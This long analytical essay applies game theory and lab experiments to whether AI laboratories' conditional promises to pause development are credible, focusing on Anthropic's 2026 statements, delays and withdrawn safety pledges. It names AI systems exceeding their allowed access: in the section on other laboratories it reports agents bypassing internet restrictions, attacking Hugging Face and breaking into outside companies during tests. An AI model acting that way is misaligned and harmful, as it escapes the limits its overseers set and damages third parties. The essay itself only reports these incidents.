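A company's expected loss from making a promise is what it would lose by keeping it, multiplied by the chance that it will have to. Suppose that a company would lose 100 units by pausing, and that it promises to pause if its four main rivals all stop. If each rival is 50% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 1/16, and the expected loss is about 6. If the company also requires a working verification system first, and the chance of anyone building one is 10%, the expected loss falls to about 0.6. Even a company that strongly opposes a pause might accept that loss in exchange for a week of good press.

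Critics think the real chances are lower still. Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". The Internet Governance Project argues that a moratorium would need every government and every computing firm to comply, and that even if inspectors could catch cheats, nobody could force a powerful state to obey. Fudan University's analysts expect that developers would go through several generations of models while diplomats negotiated. If they are right, making the conditional promise carries almost no risk.

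The conditions also protect a liar from exposure. People can often find out whether a company kept an unconditional promise to delay a model. But if the promise depends on a condition that is never met, nobody learns whether the company would have kept it.

A sincere company would also insist on conditions. In the assurance game, it gets nothing if it stops alone, so it has good reason to demand that its rivals stop and that it can verify that they have. Rivals therefore can't treat the demand for verification as a sign of bad faith, but they can ask whether a company willing to stop would need each condition. Anthropic's requirement, which covers only developers at or near the frontier, passes that test more easily than Hassabis's, which covers the whole world.

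An unconditional promise doesn't help if it is vague. On 30 November OpenAI published a statement, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, saying that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking every frontier laboratory to commit to the same. Tech Trenches noted that the statement set no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to make the commitment first, but outsiders would have trouble showing that the company had broken it.

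### When costless messages can prevent an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives the most detailed reply to Aumann. In its model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get a payoff of 0. A country that builds bears a cost that only it knows, and gains a small advantage if the other doesn't build. A country without new weapons suffers a large loss if the other builds them.

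For example, suppose the loss is 10, the advantage is 0.08, and each country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Each country has a 1% chance of having a cost below 0.08, in which case it builds whatever the other does. Otherwise, it would be happiest if nobody built. But a country with a cost of 0.15 also builds, because it has a 1% chance of losing 10 if it doesn't and would probably gain 0.08 if it does. This raises the chance that a country will build to 2.2%, which leads countries with slightly higher costs to build too, and so on. By the fifteenth step of this reasoning every country builds, although each had a 99% chance of preferring that nobody did.

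Now suppose both countries publicly call themselves a dove or a hawk before they decide whether to build. The messages don't directly change either country's payoffs, and every country wants the other not to build, even if it means to build itself. Baliga and Sjöström still find an equilibrium in which the messages affect these decisions. With the numbers above, it works as follows.

| Type of country | Chance of being this type | What it says | What it does |
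|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (high cost of building) | 80% | Dove | Holds back if both said dove, otherwise builds |
| Fairly tough (lower cost) | 6% | Hawk | Holds back if both said hawk, otherwise builds |
| Very tough (lowest cost) | 14% | Dove | Builds, though some would hold back if both said hawk |

Normal and very tough countries both say "dove" because it gives them the best chance that the other country will not build, but the very tough ones then build. A fairly tough country wants above all to match what the other does, so it says "hawk," which lowers the chance of peace but lets it know exactly what will happen.

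This is enough to stop the panic, because the fear spread step by step from tougher countries to slightly less tough ones, and it can't spread that way once the fairly tough countries have identified themselves. A normal country that hears "dove" still faces about a 15% chance that the speaker is very tough, but it would rather take that risk than pay to build. In this example both countries hold back 65% of the time, compared with never if they can't talk. If the chance that a country always builds were one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, both would hold back about 95% of the time.

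A message can therefore matter even when the most dangerous type sends the same one as the most peaceful. If the model fitted the AI race, a laboratory determined to race whatever happened would be among those calling for restraint, and it would probably be more dangerous than someone who openly rejected restraint, as Zuckerberg did. In the example, very tough countries arm alone against normal ones 22% of the time. Baliga and Sjöström accept this, because a country that intends to arm will never warn its victim.

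They illustrate the types with British and German naval policy. Churchill was a sincere dove in 1913, when he proposed that Britain and Germany suspend warship building, and Germany refused. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed a naval agreement he did not mean to keep.

The result depends on assumptions that are doubtful for AI. Countries that would build regardless must be very rare, and the advantage of building alone must be small. If a few months' lead on self-improving AI would settle the race, the advantage is enormous and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where Baliga and Sjöström say talk does not help. The model also has only two players, whose types are independent, whereas AI companies study much the same evidence about the danger. Even under these assumptions, the equilibrium in the table is only one of several. In another that Baliga and Sjöström describe, talk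 prevents the arms race only about half the time, and countries can always ignore the messages.

The political scientist Robert Trager reached a similar conclusion about hostile states using a different model. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a threatened state can back down, stand firm, arm, find allies or strike first. He found that when a state has these options, an adversary's costless statements can change what it believes about the adversary's intentions.

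### Speaking to rivals and investors at once

A company may be less willing to exaggerate to its rivals when its investors can hear. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a speaker addressing two listeners at once tells the truth if, whatever the truth is, lying would lose him more with one listener than it would gain him with the other. For example, a company might want to scare off a possible competitor but also need money from the capital market. In private, it would always tell the competitor whatever was most discouraging. In public, the competitor can learn something from the company's statements if the market matters more to the company.

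If rivals respond by stopping, a reputation for willingness is worth 3 to an unwilling laboratory, which is in the prisoner's dilemma, and 2 to a willing one, which is in the assurance game. Suppose that investors mark down any company they expect to pause. If the markdown lowers every laboratory's payoff by 2.5, the willing laboratory keeps quiet while the unwilling one still says it would stop. Only willing laboratories will say so if the markdown hurts the unwilling more, for instance if an unwilling laboratory loses 4 and a willing one loses 1. That is plausible, since a company that cares most about winning probably also cares most about raising money, but the rise in Anthropic's shares in November gives no sign that investors marked it down. If investors instead favor companies with a reputation for safety, unwilling laboratories have more reason to lie.

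Ordinary markets provide a clearer example of cheap talk that reveals something about the speaker. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8% to 12% lower than other items, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will take less for a quick sale. A patient seller could also list at a round number, but doesn't want the lower offers. Saying "we would stop if they stopped" has had no obvious drawback of this kind.

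An extra listener can also keep a conversation from conveying anything. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, they might produce only "vacuous posturing". Amodei's September essay had to address both Washington and Beijing. Its call for a large lead over China may have reassured American officials, but it gave Chinese readers grounds for suspicion.

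A company may also say different things to different audiences. In October *Politico* reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later Amodei publicly called for mandatory waits between models. Tech Trenches trusts the draft bill over the public statement. Amodei may have changed his mind in between, but a rival trying to guess what Anthropic wants would do well to read both.

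### What people do when they can promise to stop

Economists have tested Aumann's argument by paying students to play games like these. Usually the students can announce what they intend to do and are then free to do something else. The table below uses "stop" and "race" in place of the neutral labels that the students saw.

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross (1992) found that, in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the best outcome 0% of the time when neither player could send a message, 53% when one could and 90% when both could. But in their game a player who raced got 800 whatever the other did, so he had no reason to mislead the other player, and Aumann's objection did not apply.

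Clark, Kay and Sefton tested the objection directly in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997, final version 2001). They recruited 160 students at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds on computers, each round with a new partner. Some played Cooper's game. Others played a version in which a racer got 900 if his partner stopped and 700 if not, so a player who planned to race had a reason to lie and say he would stop. In this version, as in Aumann's example, a player had to be 7/8 sure that his partner would stop before stopping made sense.

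When both players in Cooper's game announced that they would stop, both did so 93% of the time, but only 25% of the time in the version that rewarded lying. Players made nearly the same announcements in both versions. In the version that rewarded lying, messages raised the share of pairs who both stopped from 5.5% to 18.5%. But the share of pairs in which one player stopped and the other raced rose from 27% to 47%, so a player who believed a promise to stop often ended up with nothing.

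Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found the opposite with 252 participants in Barcelona. One player in each pair stated his intended move by ticking a written message. Charness used three sets of payoffs, including Aumann's multiplied by ten.

| Experiment | Payoffs: both stop / race alone / both race / stop alone | Who sent messages | Both stopped, without messages | Both stopped, with messages |
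|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000 / 800 / 800 / 0 | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000 / 800 / 800 / 0 | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000 / 800 / 800 / 0 | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000 / 900 / 700 / 0 | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | 90 / 80 / 70 / 0 | One player | 17% | 86% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | 90 / 120 / 70 / 10 | One player | Not tested | 2% |

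Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, and everyone knew it, both players stopped only 38% of the time. Of the six groups, two nearly always stopped, two nearly always raced and two never settled on either.

Nobody knows exactly why Manchester and Barcelona differed. The payoffs were not the reason, because Charness also tried the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona and 84% of pairs reached the best outcome. He suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than a single message, that a written note may be more convincing than a message on a screen, or that students in the two cities expected different things of one another. If the last is right, the same message can work among people who expect others to keep their promises and fail among people who don't.

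The prisoner's dilemma tested whether the students in Barcelona were keeping their word just out of habit, and they were not. Senders promised to cooperate in 79% of cases, but about one in ten of those who promised actually cooperated.

These games all had two players. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) found that costless messages also helped larger groups reach the best outcome, in games where each player's payoff depends on the group's lowest or middle choice. The lowest-choice game is closer to a race with several laboratories, in which one holdout can prevent a pause from holding. But in all these experiments the players knew one another's payoffs and played for about £8 or $10.

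### What a rival can take from the statement

Rivals in the AI race don't know one another's payoffs, so Charness's figures have to show both whether a speaker is willing to stop and whether a willing speaker will actually stop.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an 80% chance that its one rival is in an assurance game and a 20% chance that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. In Barcelona, 95% of senders in the assurance games promised to stop, as did 79% in the prisoner's dilemma. If laboratories behaved the same way, hearing the promise would raise the chance that the rival was in an assurance game from 80% to only 83%.

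A promise to stop has a much larger effect on what willing players do. They stopped 35% of the time without messages and 94% of the time after promising to stop. So the laboratory would have put the chance of the rival stopping at around 30% before the promise and about 80% after it, which is still below the 87.5% it needs. To reach that figure, it would have had to be about 91% sure that the rival was willing before the rival spoke. On the Manchester figures, where only 45% of those who said they would stop did so, no amount of prior confidence in the rival's willingness would be enough.

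Cheap talk is therefore most useful between companies that already have good reason to think well of each other. It might help Amodei and Hassabis, if Amodei was right at Davos that the two could easily work things out. It would do little to convince Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory that the other would stop.

Rivals can learn more from a refusal to make the statement than from the statement itself. On the same figures, if a rival asked to promise stayed silent, the chance that it was willing would fall from 80% to about half. The statement is so easy to make that an executive who won't make it probably has a reason. He may want to race, but he may instead fear competition law, dislike answering activists, or think a pause unwise for now. Farrell and Rabin show that silence means little when every kind of speaker would rather say nothing. Refusing inspection is just as ambiguous. *Strategic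 Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, by Baliga and Sjostrom, models a small country that has less reason to build weapons if it refuses arms inspections, because doubt about whether it is armed already helps deter attack. A laboratory that turns away outside evaluators might likewise be hiding how far behind it is.

Silence is also informative only while some companies stay silent. As campaigners, journalists and employees press harder for the statement, refusing becomes more awkward, and companies unwilling to stop become more likely to make it anyway. If every chief executive made the statement the marchers want, willing companies might find it easier to stop together, but their rivals would no longer learn anything from who had refused.

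## What makes a conditional statement costly to make or to break

A statement is costly when the speaker loses something by making it or by going back on it. In a 1997 article on how governments convince one another that they will fight, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to create such costs. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not a war follows. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat that its own voters will punish it for dropping. Fearon called that punishment an audience cost, and the term also fits the punishment a company might face from its staff, investors or customers.

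James Fearon's "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997) models two ways leaders can make a threat credible. They can tie their hands by making the threat in public, so that backing down would hurt them politically, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilizing troops. In the model, leaders who use either method never bluff. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely, since a leader who has made a public threat finds it hard to retreat.

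The two methods also work differently when a laboratory promises restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10 for racing alone and 9 for stopping together, suppose a laboratory says it would stop if its rival did, and breaking its word would lower its payoff by 2. Racing alone would then give it 8, less than the 9 from stopping together. The laboratory is now in an assurance game and prefers to keep its word, even if it intended to cheat when it made the statement. With a penalty of 5 instead of 2, it would need to be only about 64% confident that its rival would stop, rather than 87.5%. The rival has to judge whether the penalty is real, but no longer whether the laboratory is sincere.

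Sunk costs, which a laboratory bears whether or not it keeps its word, do less to make its statement believable. With the same payoffs, getting a rival to stop is worth 3 to a dishonest laboratory that would then keep racing alone, but only 2 to an honest one that would stop too. If both must bear the same cost to be believed, the dishonest laboratory will accept any cost that the honest one would.

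### Whether audiences punish broken promises

Michael Tomz (2007) tested audience costs by describing a foreign crisis to American adults. Some read about a president who stayed out from the start, and others read about one who threatened to send troops and then didn't. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat.

Promises of restraint seem to bind less than threats do. Jack Levy and colleagues (2015) compared presidents who backed out of a threat with presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Both lost support, but the second group lost less. An AI company that promised to hold back and then raced would be like the second group. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) also found that people are more forgiving when a president says that new information changed his mind, and an AI company can nearly always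 point to new information.

Researchers who looked for audience costs in real crises found few. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) concluded that leaders avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) studied about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Audience costs might rarely be observed even if they were high, because a leader who expects punishment won't make a threat he might have to drop.

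Anthropic's June forecast that it would slow down or pause is worded in the way Snyder and Borghard describe. Gizmodo called the forecast "what feels like a halfhearted commitment". If the others stopped and Anthropic kept racing, it could say its forecast had been wrong.

### A step that only a willing laboratory would take

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that two sides that each fear exploitation can come to trust each other if one begins with a limited concession. The concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy government wouldn't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one could bear getting nothing back. Kydd used this to explain how Gorbachev's concessions reassured Western governments at the end of the Cold War.

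For example, suppose a laboratory thinks a visible step, such as delaying a model, has a 60% chance of persuading its rival to stop. The step is then worth 1.2 (60% of 2) to a willing laboratory and 1.8 (60% of 3) to an unwilling one. Suppose also that any delay harms the unwilling laboratory four times as much, because it cares more about winning.

| Size of the step | Cost to a willing laboratory | Cost to an unwilling laboratory | Who takes it |
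|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 1.2 | Both |
| Medium | 1 | 4 | Only the willing one |
| Large | 2 | 8 | Neither |

Only the medium step gives the rival any information. If the willing laboratory takes that step and the rival races anyway, the laboratory's payoff falls from 7 to 6, whereas it would have fallen to 0 if the laboratory had stopped altogether.

The example works only if the step hurts the unwilling laboratory more than the willing one. That is plausible if the step gives up part of a lead, since a lead is worth most to a company that intends to use it. It is less plausible if the step only costs money. The rival also has to be able to see the step and judge how much the laboratory gave up by taking it.

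### Who could make an AI company pay

Staff have the most leverage over a frontier laboratory, because the few people who can build its models can also get jobs at its rivals. Amodei wrote in November that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The same recruits could leave a company that broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, leading other companies to overestimate how much it matters.

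Customers have less reason to care whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He attributes this partly to models that compared poorly with rivals' models in practice. So customers punished Anthropic for falling behind, but there is no comparable sign that they punish a company for dropping a safety promise.

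Investors could sell their shares, but restraint may give them more reason to sell than a broken promise would. David Hsu, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that Anthropic is "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors can't easily replace Anthropic's leaders either. According to Mowshowitz, the founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on normal matters. This leaves them as free to drop an expensive promise as to keep it.

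The law also gives Anthropic's directors considerable discretion. They must weigh shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the people it affects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This protects them if they accept a costly pause. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for striking the wrong balance, and few shareholders are likely to sue because a company moved too fast. People harmed by a model can also sue, but over the harm, regardless of what the company had promised its rivals.

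Regulators can punish some broken promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company like Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change, so the law makes it riskier to break a promise than to withdraw one.

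### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each level. The company committed to pausing training if its models required safeguards it could not provide. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. A later version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection.

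In February 2026 the company replaced this with a policy built on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company may seldom have a large enough lead to pause.

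The visible consequence of the reversal was criticism, including from the organisers of the march in March. It did not keep investors away from the funding round in May or the share sale in November. Some researchers may have turned down jobs at the company, or argued against the change and lost, but nobody has published evidence that either happened often enough to worry a chief executive.

An earlier withdrawal had attracted even less notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of danger, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in May 2025, found that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without keeping the promise in full. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said that its current policy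 did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the original had also promised tests to warn when a model was nearing them. The main changelog on Anthropic's website did not mention that the promise had been removed, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, defended such revisions in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared companies' early safety commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company tries out and improves. Because nobody yet knows how to manage these risks, he argued, critics should look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. He has a point about technical thresholds, which are likely to be wrong at first. But an audience that expects every commitment to be revised will not punish a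 company for changing one. The February change also concerned what Anthropic would give up for safety, which is the part of the commitment a rival most needs to rely on.

Someone at another laboratory deciding how far to trust Anthropic's June sentence can therefore see that the company withdrew a firmer promise in writing and faced few consequences. They can also see that it announced the change instead of secretly breaking the promise, which is somewhat reassuring if they fear hidden cheating.

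### The delay and the 14-day rule

Anthropic then took some steps that sank costs, beginning with delaying its next model. It first disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which said it had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. On 30 November Amodei gave better alignment as a further reason. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

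Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones does not apply to security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared the model for internal use, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Mathur adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, many of them from the teams that train its models, to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

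The prospectus is the first evidence that these costs are real. Tech Trenches doubts almost everything else about the delay but accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also gives weight to the document's warning that safety measures could leave the company behind its competitors. A hundred people are only about 2% of its roughly 5,300 staff, but senior model builders are hard to replace. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. If he is right, the 14-day rule slows the work on which the company says its business depends.

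The delay is also short enough to fit Kydd's account, since Anthropic can resume within weeks if its rivals take advantage. It fits less well in other respects. A company bent on winning would also want to stop competitors and foreign governments from stealing its weights, so time spent on security protects Anthropic's lead as well as reducing it. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which suggests that the sacrifice was small, whereas Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial".

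Outsiders cannot measure what Anthropic gave up by delaying because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original start date and will not see pretraining begin. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a user called Archimedes wondered whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Others thought a fake pause unlikely, one because Anthropic would lose trust for a very minor gain and another because someone inside would blow the whistle. The risk of whistleblowing is an audience cost, with the staff as the audience, but it deters a fake pause only if the people who know the dates would recognise a breach.

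The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say in his essay whether anyone logs which projects use a new model during the two weeks. The wait is also much shorter than the one he wants the law to require. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, he has said that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one.

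Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but this is weak evidence of what the essay cost the company, because investors had known about the delay since October.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would address much of this, because someone with an employee's access could see when a training run starts and which models researchers are using. They also fit Kydd's test better than the delay does. A company that means to keep a joint pause loses little by admitting them, and one that plans to race in secret loses its secrecy. (Both give up some confidentiality, which may explain why a company with nothing to hide might still hesitate.)

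Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators since he made the commitment in September. According to Tech Trenches, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, was already inside Anthropic by then, and stayed from 12 August to 29 October. Global News reports that in October the company agreed to an assessment of its models and safety practices. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

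A company that wanted only praise would probably not have invited that finding, because it supports the argument for slowing Anthropic down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material that no other outsider has seen. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's judgement. So far METR has measured speed, and nobody has yet reported an inspector checking the pretraining date or the 14 days.

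Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the whole industry does.

### What the other laboratories did

OpenAI held back more visibly than Anthropic that autumn, but it did so after something had gone wrong. It had paused some training in the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models because an agent in a training run had bypassed its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over its own researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

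Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, citing AI safety, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). It is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up by waiting, because other companies were also postponing their offerings in a volatile market, and OpenAI still expected to list by early 2027.

After an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google acknowledged on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Later that month it announced its next model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, Business Today reported. A Meta model had also broken into another company during testing. In mid-September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together,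 according to ETV Bharat. xAI appears to have announced no slowdown since Musk wrote "Dario is right".

Anthropic's earlier pauses are similar. In August it suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments after its models got into outside systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

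A pause after an incident can be a major sacrifice, and Altman has said that slowing down hurt OpenAI's competitive position. But such a pause is weak evidence of whether a company would join a pause with others. Even a company determined to win has to stop when its agents attack strangers, if only because of lawsuits and regulators. Anthropic's November delay is the main exception in 2026, if Amodei's account is right, because it followed no incident.

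No laboratory has publicly said that it slowed down because another did, and the timing of releases suggests that none has. A week after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later, on 22 September. After OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

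Anthropic may still have responded to OpenAI less directly. It decided on the pretraining delay by late October, within weeks of OpenAI's pause. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic worried less about Chinese companies catching up because they were falling behind, and noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn. If a rival's troubles meant that Anthropic would lose less ground by delaying, that would explain the timing without any reciprocity. The two companies might also have reached a private understanding, which competition law would give them a reason not to publicize, but no evidence of one has appeared.

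The closest thing to an answer came on transparency. After Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match him, the news agency ANI reported. Admitting an inspector is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run, and Altman had promised only to follow a step that Anthropic had already taken, so he did not have to guess whether his rival meant it.

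## Whether the statements mark a point where agreement could settle

When Altman matched Amodei's offer on embedded evaluators, he only had to accept a single proposal. A slowdown could take dozens of forms, so laboratories that all want one could still fail to agree on which. Supporters of conditional pause statements think "we stop if you all stop" would help them agree, because all the negotiators would already have heard of it.

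### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people choose among many possible agreements. He called an option a focal point if people settle on it without agreeing in advance, because it stands out to all of them. In one example, two commanders would each rather halt than fight, but they can't talk. If a river runs between their armies, both may stop at it, because each expects the other to expect this. The river may leave one commander with much less land, but Schelling thought that commander would have to accept it, since he couldn't count on the enemy to stop anywhere else.

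Schelling also discussed poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies kept off the battlefield in the Second World War. "No gas" means the same thing to everyone, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. A limit on quantity is also easier to erode than a ban. If two sides agree on ten units, the one that uses eleven can call the difference trivial, and the same argument then works for twelve. Under a ban, both sides know that the first use is a breach.

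A sharp limit still works only if both sides want to keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing wherever the limit is set, so a focal point helps only companies that would keep to a pause if they could agree on its terms. A sharp limit also doesn't make secret breaches easier to detect.

### What happens when one side gains more

Focal points work best when people gain equally from any matching choice. If two strangers win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, both can choose heads because people say "heads" before "tails". Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested Schelling's informal puzzles of this kind under controlled conditions. A review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, reports that people easily find the salient answer in such games and that many later experiments have had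 the same result.

Even a small difference in payoffs can keep people from settling on an obvious choice. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between options labelled X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two random players would match 64% of the time. When a match instead paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, with X favouring one player and Y the other, only 52% chose X and the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from random choice. Players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did, as if each expected the other to hold out for the extra ten cents. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players chose the label that paid them more, and they matched a little under half the time. Similarly, when players chose between Chicago buildings, 90% chose the Sears Tower if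 the payoffs were equal, but only 60% did if they were $100 and $101.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, had better results with a game that looks more like a negotiation. Each player had a base on a grid, with two discs of stated value between the bases. Without talking, each player claimed any discs they wanted, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games, each base had a disc close to it, which suggested how to divide them. In others, the positions of the discs didn't suggest a division.

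| Values of the two discs | Players claiming the nearer disc (left / right) | Share of the money earned, with the hint | Share earned, without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 76% / 78% | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 66% / 62% | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 66% / 52% | 37% | 35% |

The hint still helped when the gap was small, but by 10 to 1 it was almost useless. In a later experiment, the same player came out ahead whichever option the pair chose, so the only thing left to disagree about was the inequality itself. Even with payoffs of 17 and 4, these pairs matched more often than pairs in which each player preferred a different option. Most of the failures to match came from disagreement over which option to choose.

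Unlike these players, AI laboratories can talk to each other. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, gave pairs 90 seconds to make claims and counter-claims to discs worth money on a screen. Most pairs looked for the least unequal deal among those that left no money unclaimed. The position of the discs mattered only when several deals were equally good by both standards, and then it influenced who got more. Schelling had expected such hints to work in open bargaining too. If AI talks went the same way, negotiators would use a familiar slogan only to choose among deals they had already judged worthwhile and roughly fair.

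### A leader and a trailing rival

Fairness is harder to define when the parties start from different positions. In a 1992 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt two players four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and the players had to agree how to divide it. When each held two aces, 95% asked for £5. When one held three and the other held one, two answers stood out: an equal split, or £7.50 and £2.50 in proportion to the aces. Among the players with one ace, 48% asked for £5 and 33% for £2.50. Among those with three, 52% asked for £5, 12% for £7.50 and 24% for £6, a compromise that left them with nothing if the other player asked for £5. If these players had been paired at random, at least 17% of pairs would have failed to agree, compared with at most 10% when each player held two aces.

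Laboratories that agreed to stop would face the same choice. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong written before the September summit between Trump and Xi, points out that under a freeze at today's frontier, each company could stay at its current level, or those behind could catch up with the leader and then stop. The leader will think the first option is fair because it lets each company keep what it has built, and the trailing company will prefer the second because it sets the same limit for everyone.

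Suppose both versions are better than racing, and each company gains 3 from the version it prefers and 1 from the other, but nothing unless they choose the same one. If they can't communicate and neither version stands out, the standard prediction is that each chooses its favourite three times in four. They then agree only 37.5% of the time, and each gains 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it would gain if both chose the version it likes less.

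"Stop if all stop" does not favour either version, so it would not help them choose, though something else, such as a precedent, might. The post's model is the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. An equivalent for AI would limit how close anyone could come to a dangerous system, so it would restrict the leader first.

People in different countries may also find different options obvious. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) gave players in India and the United States three options, one paying both players equally and two favouring one player. When the experimenters highlighted an unequal option, the Indian players were more likely than the Americans to follow the prompt. When they highlighted the equal one, the Americans responded more strongly. Nobody has run this test on American and Chinese officials, but American negotiators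 shouldn't assume that a line that seems natural to them also seems natural to their Chinese counterparts.

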